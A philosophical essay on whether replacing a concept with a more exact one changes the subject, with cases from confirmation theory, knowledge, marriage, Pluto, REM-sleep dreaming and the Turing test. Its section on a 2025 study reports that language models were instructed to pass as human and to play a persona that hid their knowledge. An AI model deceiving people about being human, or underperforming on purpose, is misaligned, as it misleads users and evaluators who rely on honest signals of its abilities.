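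In this example, the discovery that Nicod had left something out is the safest of the three results, because it would stand even if Maher's definition were poor. The argument from past agreement is weaker, because it depends on how closely the new case resembles the cases already checked. With soup, bathwater and the weather, a higher temperature usually goes with feeling warmer. But on a frosty morning a steel railing feels colder than a wooden fence at the same temperature, because steel draws heat out of the hand faster. Judging from the earlier cases, we would wrongly expect the railing and the fence to feel equally cold.

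The translated proof gives the best support because it is about the ordinary concept. Strawson could ask why we needed the exact concept if the final argument doesn't use it. Pinder, who calls Maher's method "argument by analogy", answers that the theorist has to introduce the exact concept before proving anything about it. The new concept may therefore be essential to finding the solution, which is more than Strawson allowed. Pinder adds that Strawson was right to insist that someone still has to explain how the two concepts are related.

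Even a perfect argument against N would apply only to someone with no background evidence. Every ornithologist has some, so it remains open whether a black raven supports the law for people who actually study ravens. If Nicod had working scientists in mind, Maher has answered a related but different question.

### Keeping the old concept or dropping it

Maher's method requires both concepts, because he draws a conclusion about the old one from a result about the new one. Pinder therefore distinguishes *partial* explication, in which a theorist introduces the new concept but keeps using the old one, from *full* explication, in which the theorist introduces the new concept and stops using the old one.

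A theorist has to stop using the old concept only in the theoretical work for which she designed the replacement. A physicist who has fully explicated "warmer" can still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. But if she also uses "warmer" for convenience when she theorises about pressure and volume, her explication is only partial. Pinder doesn't think theorists need to follow one policy in every case. They have a reason to drop the old concept when discoveries show that it is unfit for its purpose, and otherwise they may keep it or drop it.

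Pinder says a theorist could drop the old concept and bring it back briefly, just to draw Maher's kind of conclusion. But the theorist would then be using both concepts side by side in that argument, so the explication would be partial there, whatever she does elsewhere.

Strawson's charge applies only to full explication. Partial explication keeps the old concept, so people can still state the original question and check any proposed answer against it. But partial explication can also mislead, because theorists often use the old word for the new concept. If "warm" has both an exact and an everyday sense, a writer can prove something about the exact sense and state it in words that readers will take in the everyday sense. Brun warns that confusion is much more likely when one word expresses both a more and a less exact concept within the same system. So the old concept has to stay in use,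 and readers have to be able to tell which concept a sentence is about.

### Three kinds of question

If a theorist does drop the old concept, whether she has changed the subject depends on what the question was about. Pinder considers a puzzle that arises from a concept, a question about the thing the concept refers to, and a question about a whole range of phenomena. He uses the example of "knowledge" to show how the answer differs between these cases.

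The puzzle is the argument that you don't know you are sitting in a chair, since you might be dreaming. Suppose a philosopher replaces "knowledge" with a *contextualist* concept, on which the standard for knowing something varies with the conversation. In an ordinary conversation, where nobody has mentioned dreams, the standard is low and the sentence "You know you are in a chair" is true. Once somebody brings up vivid dreams, the standard rises and the same sentence becomes false.

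If we rebuild the dreaming argument with this concept, it still looks convincing because each step is correct in some conversation, but the argument as a whole is not valid in any single conversation. The philosopher can therefore explain what went wrong (the standard shifted partway through) and why nobody noticed (the word stayed the same). This would meet both of Strawson's demands, even though the philosopher has dropped the ordinary concept. Pinder claims only that replacing the concept in this way need not change the subject, not that contextualism solves the problem of scepticism.

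Now suppose the replacement is a *reliabilist* concept, on which a true belief counts as knowledge if it came from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight. Your belief that you are in a chair may well have come from such a process, even if a vivid dream would feel the same. The step from "you can't tell this from a dream" to "you don't know" no longer looks plausible, so the puzzle doesn't arise. But Strawson's charge is correct here, because we still don't know why that step seemed plausible when it was about ordinary knowledge.

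The objection is correct for the same reason if the philosopher borrows *tacit knowledge* from psychology. Tacit knowledge is, roughly, information stored in some part of the mind, such as the visual system or our command of our native language, and it need not be true. Your visual system may well hold such information about the chair whether or not you can rule out that you are dreaming.

Strawson expected concepts designed for science to change the subject, and Pinder agrees that they typically do when they fully replace a concept that gives rise to a philosophical puzzle. But the reliabilist concept, which comes from philosophy, also changes the subject, and Pinder thinks even a concept designed to be as similar as possible to the ordinary one might do so. His test is to rebuild the puzzling argument with the new concept. If we can do that naturally, and can see why each step would seem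 sound and the conclusion unacceptable, the philosopher is still dealing with the original puzzle. Applying the test takes some judgement, and Pinder admits that people could disagree with him about the contextualist case.

A second philosopher may want to understand knowledge itself, as a chemist wants to understand water rather than the concept of water. This approach fits with *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head. People referred to water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition. If "knowledge" similarly refers to some real mental state, philosophers could discover that many of our beliefs about it are wrong.

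A philosopher studying knowledge can use a new concept alongside the old one without changing the subject, because the old word still refers to what she is studying. If she drops the old word, she needs evidence that the new one refers to the same thing, and she may have to understand knowledge fairly well already to get it. Pinder therefore concludes that the charge of changing the subject holds unless the philosopher can show that the reference is the same, and that if she can, her new concept is probably only a minor help.

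A third philosopher wants to classify all the states people can be in when they believe, doubt, guess or find something out. She starts from everyday categories such as belief and knowledge, but doesn't assume that the best classification will keep them. If a system without "knowledge" explains how people form and revise their beliefs better than any rival, she has answered her question. She would be changing the subject only if her replacement were not about such states at all. Pinder's example is replacing "knowledge" with "truth", which he can't imagine a serious philosopher doing.

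These are his verdicts for a full explication of "knowledge":

| Replacement for "knowledge" | Solving the puzzle about dreams | Understanding knowledge itself | Classifying the states people can be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualist knowledge | May be essential | A minor help, or open to the charge | May be essential |
| Reliabilist knowledge | Changes the subject | A minor help, or open to the charge | May be essential |
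| Tacit knowledge | Changes the subject | A minor help, or open to the charge | May be essential |
| Truth | Changes the subject | A minor help, or open to the charge | Changes the subject |

"May be essential" means only that nothing rules the replacement out in advance. The concept could still be useless.

A philosopher can also leave "knowledge" alone and give a more exact definition of another term in the argument, such as "sensory experience". Pinder thinks this is harmless, even if the old concept of sensory experience disappears, because the puzzle about knowledge is still there. But the new definition mostly helps people state the puzzle rather than solve it.

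Pinder doesn't claim that his list of questions is complete. Questions about how we ought to act, for example, may not belong to any of the three kinds. And someone who wants to solve the puzzle, understand knowledge and classify the states will probably need three different definitions.

### What keeps the topic the same

For the second philosopher, the deciding question is whether the new concept is still about the same thing. This problem now has a large literature in *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) report that the philosopher Herman Cappelen, in his book *Fixing Language*, calls the general worry "Strawson's Challenge". They quote his warning that an answer given in revised terms may leave us with "the illusion of an answer".

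In *‘You’re changing the subject’*, Belleri examines three proposals about what a replacement has to preserve, and applies two of them to marriage. Some people once used the word only for a union between a man and a woman, and many now use it for same-sex couples too. The question is whether they are still talking about the same thing.

On Sarah Sawyer's account, a replacement keeps the same subject if the word still refers to the same thing. She holds that "marriage" refers to a social institution whose nature was never fully up to us or fully known to us. People used to believe that only a man and a woman could marry, and they later changed their minds about the institution. The concept stayed the same, just as the concept of water did when people discovered what water is made of.

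Belleri objects that whether people are discussing the same subject can depend on how they describe a thing as well as on which thing it is. Someone in the 1950s who described marriage as part of a patriarchal order and someone who now describes it as a partnership of equals may be referring to the same institution. It would still be reasonable to say that they are discussing different subjects, and she sees no general reason to ignore this.

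Brun gives an example that seems to raise a stronger objection. Mathematicians who build arithmetic out of sets can define the number two as {{∅}}, as Ernst Zermelo did, or as {∅, {∅}}, as John von Neumann did, where ∅ is the set with no members. These are different sets, so "two" can't have referred to both all along. Yet either definition works for arithmetic, and it would be odd to accuse Zermelo or von Neumann of changing the subject when he adds two and two. So a replacement can succeed without keeping the original term's reference.

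Brun concludes that similarity can't always mean that the old and new concepts apply to the same things. He requires the new concept to do the old one's job in the contexts that matter. This puts him close to the view that the topic stays the same as long as the concept's function does. Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, argues that a revision escapes the objection if the old concept survives the changes, and that it survives only if its function stays the same.

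Sally Haslanger also defends the idea. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger 2020) treats the content of a concept as a way of dividing up possible individuals. "Dog", for example, separates dogs from everything else. On this view, allowing same-sex couples to marry changes the content of "marriage" because it moves the dividing line. A defender of functions can reply that the concept still serves the same purpose.

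Belleri points out that we can describe a concept's job broadly or narrowly. On the broad description, "marriage" picks out unions in which two consenting adults take on duties of care towards each other and their family, as it did in 1950. On the narrow description, the 1950 concept picked out such unions within a system that assumed husbands and wives had different roles, and today's concept does not. Both descriptions are accurate, though the narrow one tells us more. People can therefore defend either answer to whether the subject has changed by choosing the description that supports it.

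Whether a replacement serves the same purpose as the original concept can depend on how narrowly that purpose is described. Brun gives the example of "berry", which botanists define in a way that excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. The botanist and the cook share a purpose if the concept is for sorting fruit, but not if it is for sorting fruit for pudding. Brun avoids this difficulty by asking only about the purpose at hand. The definition is fine for botany, but a cook who asked for berries and got an aubergine could fairly complain that the botanist had changed the subject. He holds that people have to spell out what "changing the subject" means case by case.

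Cappelen's own answer is looser than either of these. He thinks people can share a *topic* even when their words differ in meaning and apply to different things. As evidence, he points to how we report what others say. One speaker says "Charles is old", meaning old for a golfer, and another says "Charles is old", meaning old for a king. A third person can truly report that both said Charles is old, so the two speakers share a topic.

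But another reporter can just as truly say that they disagreed, or at least said different things, for example when we are choosing a golf partner and only one of the remarks is useful to us. Belleri therefore thinks that these reports are too unstable to show that a topic has stayed the same. Knoll (2020), in *Verbal disputes and topic continuity*, raises what may be the more serious objection, that accounts of this sort make merely verbal disputes easier to miss. If two people use "marriage" in different senses, telling them that they share a topic encourages them to keep arguing when they should ask each other what they mean. Knoll would rather admit that conceptual engineers change topics, and ask that the changes be for the better.

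Belleri thinks the three proposals fail for a common reason, which is that the question "What is this about?" has both a strict and a loose answer. For example, if Mia looks at some olive-green leaves and says they are green, her remark is strictly about their being olive-green, since that is what she has in mind, but loosely about their being green in any shade. Defenders of a revised concept can point to a subject loose enough to have stayed the same, and critics can point to one strict enough to have changed, so neither side can win. She concludes that conceptual engineers may dismiss the objection until the critics say which sense they mean, though misunderstandings and interrupted inquiries remain practical problems.

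This is a good diagnosis of the general debate, but her own example suggests a way to settle particular cases. The shade matters to someone testing whether Mia can recognise olive-green as a kind of green, but not to someone who wants more greenery on a balcony. Belleri says that either sense can be legitimate, depending on the purpose, and that nothing decides between them in general. But a person with a particular question has a purpose, and once we know it, we can often tell how strict to be without a theory of topics. Kocurek (2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, where he argues that the problem arises only when people fail to say what they are replacing and what topic they are discussing.

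Work from 2025 has not settled how much must stay the same when one concept replaces another. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, holds that some revisions must keep exactly the same subject matter. Cui (2025) argues that critics should not demand continuity of subject matter. On this view, an answer can still be relevant after the topic has changed, because the new concept can share the features of the old one that made people interested in the question.

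To judge a replacement, we need to know whether it keeps the particular features that interested the asker. Cui is right that an answer can still be relevant after a change of topic, but a relevant answer may not be enough. A thermometer reading is relevant to whether a plate feels cold to somebody with hot hands, but we can't settle that question from the reading alone.

One way to judge whether a replacement changes the subject is to check whether people can still draw the inferences they drew with the old concept. Belleri reports that McPherson and Plunkett count such inferences, along with successful communication, among the things that can provide continuity, and that how much each matters depends on the speakers' interests. One of their examples is free will. Suppose a philosopher redefines it so that people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did.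 Someone who cared about free will because it implied that people could have acted otherwise may no longer be able to draw that conclusion, so learning whether people have "free will" in the new sense may not settle what she wanted to know.

### A test in five steps

We can combine these points into a procedure for judging a replacement. We judge a definition relative to a particular question, so the same definition can pass for one question and fail for another.

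1. **Write down the question as people asked it.** Use their words, and add what they wanted to know it for. If the sentence turns out to be incomplete, as Nicod's was, complete it the way the asker would.
2. **Decide which kind of question it is.** It may be about a puzzle in the concept, about the thing the concept refers to, or about a range of phenomena.
3. **Say whether the old concept stays in use.** If it does, people can compare the two. If it doesn't, a puzzle has to reappear in the new terms, and a question about a thing needs evidence that the new term refers to that thing.
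4. **Name the inferences that must carry over.** Ask what the person would have concluded from a "yes" and from a "no".
5. **Check each of them.** See whether the conclusion still follows when the "yes" or "no" is about the new concept. If an important one fails, the new result doesn't answer the old question, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

The fourth step requires the most judgement, because a critic can always list so many inferences that no replacement would pass, and a defender can list so few that any would. It helps to write the list before looking at the new definition and to let the people who asked the question correct the list.

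The 2006 definition of "planet" is a useful test case because people used the word to ask several different questions. According to Pinder, astronomers had found many rocky and icy objects with orbits and sizes much like Pluto's. One of these, Eris, is more massive than Pluto, and nobody could say whether it was a tenth planet. The new definition excludes both Pluto and Eris because neither has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit.

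The astronomers wanted to know how to classify the bodies that orbit the Sun. This is a question about a range of phenomena, so they were free to drop the old concept from this part of their work, and they did. They still needed a few inferences to carry over. If one body is a planet, then another that resembles it in all the respects that matter should be a planet too. A planet should also differ from the many small bodies in some way that an astronomer can state. The old concept supported neither inference, since Pluto was on the list, Eris was in doubt, and no accepted rule separated them. The new definition classifies the two alike by a stated criterion. It also keeps the uncontroversial cases, from Mercury to Neptune.

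"Pluto is a planet" is false under the new definition, but the astronomers didn't need to keep it true, because they were trying to decide the status of bodies like Pluto. So they did not change the subject. Carnap would have asked how many general laws the new concept appears in, which may not be the best measure of its success. Pinder proposes to judge fruitfulness by the aims of the inquiry, and he thinks the new concept was fruitful because it gave astronomers a principled, standardised classification. Philip Kitcher, whom he cites, had already argued that counting laws is a poor measure in biology and the earth sciences.

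Suppose a child asks whether other stars have planets. She wants to know whether anything like the Earth or Jupiter orbits them. If we apply the 2006 wording literally, the answer is no, because it requires a planet to orbit the Sun. She would wrongly infer that nothing like the Earth or Jupiter orbits another star. Used this way, the definition changes the subject. But the astronomers didn't use it this way. They limited it to planets in the Solar System in the title of their resolution.

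The question "Were people wrong when they said that there were nine planets?" is harder. If it is about what "planet" referred to, a "yes" would imply that Pluto had never belonged to that kind and that astronomers discovered this. The old word would then have to have referred to bodies that had cleared their orbits, before anyone had made this a condition. The eight remaining planets have all cleared their orbits, which is some evidence that it did. But all nine are nearly round and orbit the Sun, so it isn't clear which of the two groups the old word picked out. Without better evidence, we can't infer "they were wrong" from "Pluto is not a planet", and we should say what Carnap said about whales and fish, that people changed a rule of language for good reasons.

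The old concept of a planet also contains a puzzle that might have interested Strawson. Pluto is a planet, and if Pluto is a planet, so is anything with much the same size and orbit. There are many such objects, so there are many more than nine planets. But surely we hadn't overlooked most of the planets. The 2006 definition removes the puzzle by making the first premise false, but it doesn't explain why that premise had seemed beyond question. Most of us probably learned the word from a list of nine names that included Pluto, and never had a rule that we could apply to a tenth object. We can find this out by thinking about how people learned the old word, without consulting the new definition.

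## Two earlier cases: dreaming and thinking machines

The astronomers who redefined "planet" already knew the relevant facts about Pluto and only had to decide how to classify it. Often, though, people want a new definition because they can't observe what they are asking about. Nobody can observe another person's dream, and people disagree about what to look for in a machine that might be thinking. In the 1950s researchers proposed testing for dreaming by recording eye movements, and for thinking by playing a guessing game with typed messages. Philosophers objected to both tests, and later experiments bear on who was right.

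### Waking people to ask about their dreams

In 1957 the sleep researchers William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman published a study that looked for an objective sign of dreaming. Several times a night, a sleeper's eyes move rapidly under closed lids, during periods now called rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Kleitman and Eugene Aserinsky had already found that people who wake during these periods usually remember a dream.

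Knowt's *Relation of Eye Movements During Sleep to Dream Activity*, a set of study notes on the 1957 paper, describes how seven men and two women slept in the laboratory with electrodes near their eyes and on their scalps. A doorbell woke them at various times of night, and they told a recording machine whether they had been dreaming and what about. To avoid giving hints, the experimenter did not communicate with them until they had answered. A report counted as a dream only if it was coherent and fairly detailed.

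The sleepers recalled a dream in 152 of 191 awakenings from REM sleep (80%) and in 11 of 160 awakenings from other sleep (7%), according to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*. Their expectations seem to have made little difference. The experimenters told one man that they would wake him only when he was dreaming, then woke him at random, and his reports fitted the pattern as well as the other sleepers' did.

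Two further results tied the eye movements more closely to the dreams. When the bell woke sleepers either 5 or 15 minutes into a REM period, all but one were good at judging which from how much they had dreamed. The direction of the movements also seemed to match the dream. One sleeper woken after a minute of mostly vertical movement had been dreaming of climbing ladders, and another of throwing basketballs at a net. The only sleeper woken after purely horizontal movement had been dreaming of watching two people throw tomatoes at each other. There were only four awakenings of these two kinds, so the evidence is weak, but the match is hard to explain if the movements are random twitches.

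Dement and Kleitman concluded that researchers could measure dreaming objectively by recording eye movements, without relying on people's patchy memories. They admitted they could not be certain that nobody dreamed at other times, but thought it unlikely. They suggested that the 11 exceptions were memories of dreams from an earlier REM period. In support, they said most of these reports came within eight minutes of the end of such a period, though by the counts Knowt gives, only five of the 11 did.

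Dement and Kleitman also treated the 39 REM awakenings in which the sleeper reported no dream as failures of recall, noting that about half came in the first two hours of sleep. In all, the sleeper's report conflicted with the eye movements in 50 of 351 awakenings, and Dement and Kleitman generally relied on the eye movements.

### Malcolm's objection and Putnam's reply

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm objected in his book *Dreaming* (1959). He was attacking what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* calls the received view, that dreams are conscious experiences during sleep. His argument about eye movements runs roughly as follows:

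1. In the basic sense of the word, the criterion of someone's having dreamed is that she tells a dream on waking.
2. If scientists make eye movements the criterion, they will say that some people dreamed who have no dream to tell, and that others did not dream although they tell one.
3. A word with a different criterion expresses a different concept.
4. So the scientists have created a new concept and given it the old name.

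For Malcolm, a "criterion" is more than good evidence because it settles, as part of a word's meaning, whether the word applies. Although he did not think a dream is only the story people tell about it, he held that a dream has no precise date in physical time. He therefore couldn't accept that Dement and Kleitman had found out how long dreams last. On his view, they had found a connection between eye movements and the stories people tell afterwards.

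This objection has some merit. In 1957, researchers had to ask sleepers whether they had dreamed. If eye movements were the criterion, a sleeper would need the researchers' measurements to find out whether she had dreamed.

Hilary Putnam rejected the third step of Malcolm's argument in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962), replying that scientists who adopt a new test can be learning more about the same thing. For example, doctors used to recognise diabetes by thirst and sweet urine, and now they measure blood sugar. They diagnose it in some people who feel well, but nobody thinks the doctors are talking about a new disease.

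Putnam seems to be right about the third step. It resembles Bridgman's rule that each way of measuring length defines its own concept, and it is just as hard to accept. The first step is doubtful too. People say that a dog twitching in its sleep is dreaming, although the dog can't report a dream. And someone who remembers nothing on waking may recall a dream at lunch. Malcolm could answer that these are not the basic sense of the word, but then he has to explain why sleep researchers should be interested in the basic sense rather than another.

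But Putnam's reply doesn't show that eye movements are a good test. They are a good test only if the eye movements and the stories come from the same process in the sleeper, as high blood sugar and thirst both come from diabetes. The ladders and basketballs suggest that they sometimes do. Whether this process occurs *only* in REM sleep is a further question, which philosophers can't answer by thinking about the word "dream".

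### Dreams outside REM sleep

Later research counted against equating dreaming with REM sleep. Domhoff (2005) reports that the neuropsychologist Mark Solms claimed his studies of people with brain injuries proved that dreaming is possible without REM sleep. Researchers who woke healthy people from lighter stages of non-REM sleep also collected many reports that met the same definition of a dream as REM reports of similar length.

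If "dreaming" meant REM sleep, Solms's claim would contradict itself, and researchers could reject it without studying any patients. They instead treated it as a claim that evidence could support or refute, so they were still using the old concept and taking REM sleep as a fallible sign of it. This supports Putnam, because scientists had learned something new about dreaming rather than applying the word to a different subject. It also supports part of Malcolm's view, because the evidence for a dream without REM sleep has to include someone's report of the dream. When reports conflicted with eye movements, researchers could use the reports to correct the theory.

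A researcher who treats the sign as a definition can't make that correction. Dement and Kleitman didn't quite treat it as one, but their handling of the 11 exceptions shows how it happens. They had a plausible account of why a person might wake from non-REM sleep and report a dream, so they didn't need to consider that the person had been dreaming during that sleep. If Solms is right, some of the six who woke more than eight minutes after a REM period may have been.

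### Turing's new question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define the question's terms. He said that if we had to find the meaning of "think" in common usage, we would have to look for the answer in an opinion poll, which is absurd. He proposed to replace the question with a less ambiguous one that was "closely related to it."

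This is a weak reason for ignoring common usage. We might learn from a poll what people mean by "think" without learning whether machines do it, just as we can't learn whether whales have gills from a poll about the word "fish". Carnap's first step, clarifying the old concept, doesn't require a poll anyway. Turing skipped this step, so he never said which features of thinking his new question had to preserve.

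Turing's new question is about a party game, which he called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions by typewriter. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often if a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, he has the machine play against a man. Most people who run the game now ask the interrogator to tell a person from a machine.

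Turing thought the game had two advantages. It separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since a machine isn't penalized for its looks or voice, and it lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

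In places Turing seems to want his new question to replace the old one entirely. He says that his questions about the game "replace our original", which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also says that we can't altogether abandon the original, because people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate, and he goes on to discuss nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He treats success in the game as a sign of thinking, but allows that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it plays badly. He calls this a very strong objection, though he says that we needn't worry about it if a machine plays well.

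Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not his standard for passing. He also expected that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A change in opinion might come from an answer to his original question, but a change in the use of words would not, since people in 2000 could then say "machines think" and mean something that nobody in 1950 had asked about.

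The objection closest to Malcolm's came from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that if we demand to know what it is like to be the machine before we call it a thinker, we should demand the same of other people, and then each of us could be sure only of himself. He thought Jefferson would rather accept the game as a test than accept that conclusion. Turing noted that examiners already use something like the game when they question a student aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day", and the author replying that it wouldn't scan.

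### Block's machine with stored replies

Many readers have taken Turing to define intelligence operationally, as passing his test. The philosopher Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that on this reading the test can't be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passes is really intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else, so his question is close to Turing's original question.

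Block first removed the interrogators from the test, because they may be gullible or may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. In his version, something is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that meets this standard and, in his view, has no intelligence.

Suppose conversations last an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A team of programmers writes a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the interrogator might type next, and so on until the hour is up. For consistency, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints the stored reply. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

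The memory would have to be enormous. If the interrogator had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, the programmers would need ten replies for the first turn, a hundred for the second, and 111,110 in total for five turns. For an hour of ordinary English, Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine need only be logically possible. If intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, however large its memory.

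Block also considers the charge that *he* is changing the subject, by adding a condition about what goes on inside the machine to a word that we normally apply on the basis of behaviour. He replies with the example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who find this out will stop taking his play as a sign of genius, without changing what they mean by "genius". Block cites Putnam's view that something can look like a typical member of a natural kind and turn out not to belong to it. Putnam used this idea to defend a scientific test for dreaming, but it also works against a test for thinking. If scientists can learn more about thinking, they may learn that something that passes the test doesn't think.

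Block's machine refutes the test as a definition, but it is a weaker objection to the test as an explication. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the old concept and the new, so the two can disagree about one bizarre case and the new one can still be acceptable. Block anticipates this defense. He imagines someone offering the repaired test as a reconstruction of our vague everyday concept, to be judged by how fruitful it is in psychology, and replies that nobody had given the slightest reason to expect it to be fruitful. This rightly puts the burden on the defender, since anyone who allows the new concept to differ from the old one has to say what we gain.

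The machine also has little bearing on systems that people can build. No real computer could store all those conversations, so a real one that passes a long and varied test must be doing something else. Block suspected that a smaller store, with some tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. He had seen how far tricks could go in ELIZA, a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It looks for words such as "father" in what the user types and responds with a stock remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

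### Language models in the imitation game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes before judging which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

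All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, and some facts about the game and recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than five words, and doesn't know a lot or pretend to.

This is how often interrogators picked each machine as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
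|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the actual humans. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass. They also count LLaMa's 56% as a pass, because interrogators couldn't reliably tell it from a person. Turing's forecast required interrogators to be wrong only 30% of the time. By that measure, both models succeeded overall even without the persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

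Other versions of the game have produced mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish. Most participants (83%) already used such models, and the judges had to give a verdict after every answer. Spoken conversation seems to be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% when one of the speakers was a machine. Turing deliberately kept voices out of the game, so this result doesn't count against his forecast.

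### Whom the result satisfied

Jones and Bergen don't claim that their 2025 experiment shows that machines think. They say that the game fundamentally tests how humanlike a system is, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

Their results support this. ELIZA, a set of keyword rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and essays. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, partly by making it seem to know less. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than when they relied on most other reasons. Turing had half expected this. He said a machine in the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away, and the wrong sum among his sample answers fits that remark. But if a player has to hide its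 abilities to win, we can't use its score to measure them.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain the models' wins, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person to win. This argument is not very convincing. The real person was also a stranger sending a few short messages, and a model might beat that person by imitating a bored teenager well.

Did passing the test settle the original question for the people who had asked it? Turing himself wanted to know whether a digital computer could do well in the game. For five-minute games with ordinary interrogators, the answer is yes, and he would have been entitled to say so.

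Some of Turing's opponents held that God gives souls only to human beings, and he guessed that they wouldn't be interested in any criterion. Others argued from Gödel's theorem that any given machine must fail on some questions. Turing expected them to accept the game as a basis for discussion, but people who chat about the weather for five minutes are unlikely to ask such a question.

Jefferson wanted to know whether the machine felt anything, and the result doesn't show whether it did. The experiment didn't even include a searching examination of someone's understanding of a poem, which Turing thought would win Jefferson over. Language models could probably answer Turing's questions about the sonnet. But he published the questions with good answers, so a model could have learned the answers from his paper, and the examiner would again have to ask whether it had learned them parrot fashion.

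The result hasn't ended the public argument either. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, takes claims that language models think like humans as a sign of how gullible people in San Francisco are. One writer's view doesn't establish "general educated opinion", but anyone who says that machines think should still expect to be contradicted.

### Applying the five steps

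The test for changing the subject gives different results in the two cases:

| Step | Eye movements and dreaming | The imitation game and thinking |
|---|---|---|
| What did people ask? | When do people dream, and for how long? | Can machines think? |
| What kind of question is it? | About a thing, dreaming | For Turing, about what computers could do; for Jefferson, about a thing, thinking |
| Does the old concept stay in use? | Yes, researchers still ask sleepers about their dreams | Turing wanted to replace it but kept discussing it, and later experimenters use both |
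| What should follow from a "yes"? | If we wake her now, she will probably have a dream to tell | It works out its own replies; for Jefferson, it also has feelings |
| What should follow from a "no"? | If we wake her now, she will have none | It does not do these things |
| Do these inferences carry over? | Mostly, with known exceptions | Not from a "no", as Turing admitted, and not safely from a "yes" |

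Researchers who treat eye movements as a sign of dreaming don't change the subject. REM sleep is good evidence that a sleeper is dreaming, and its absence is weaker evidence that she isn't. But if researchers define dreaming as REM sleep, the second inference fails for anyone who dreams outside it, and Malcolm is then right that they have changed the subject.

The imitation game doesn't change the subject for Turing, since he chose the new question and said what he wanted from it. It does change the subject for Jefferson, and for anyone else who wants to know whether a machine works out its own replies, because Block's machine would pass without doing so. Real systems are not built like Block's machine, but a pass doesn't show how they work, and the results for ELIZA and GPT-4o suggest that interrogators weren't judging how the replies were produced.

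The main difference between the cases is that Dement and Kleitman could compare their new test with an older one. They woke people 351 times and counted how often the eye movements agreed with what the sleepers said. Anyone who thinks they drew the wrong conclusion can point to the 50 disagreements and collect more. Nobody can do the same for the imitation game. We can check that it works for people, whose ability to think was never in doubt, but there is no list of machines that everyone already agrees can think.

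We also have reason to trust what sleepers report about themselves, since we have dreamed too and know what they are talking about. If a language model says that it is thinking, that is weak evidence, because its developers trained it on text by people who say such things. Block's example suggests checking how a machine produces its replies instead. We decide that his machine doesn't think when we learn how it produces them, and an interrogator who sees only the typed messages can't learn that.

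## What people ask when they ask whether an AI system understands or reasons

Turing declined to say what he meant by "think", and people who ask whether an AI system understands or reasons seldom say what they mean either. Carnap would have asked them to start with examples, if only to set some uses aside. Someone who says "I understand you're leaving on Friday" means she has heard that you are, and an understanding boss is a kind one. A spreadsheet "understands" dates if it accepts them as input. We can also set aside the use of "reason" in "the reason for the delay", and the label "reasoning model", which developers give to systems that write out intermediate steps before answering. The label doesn't settle whether writing those steps amounts to reasoning.

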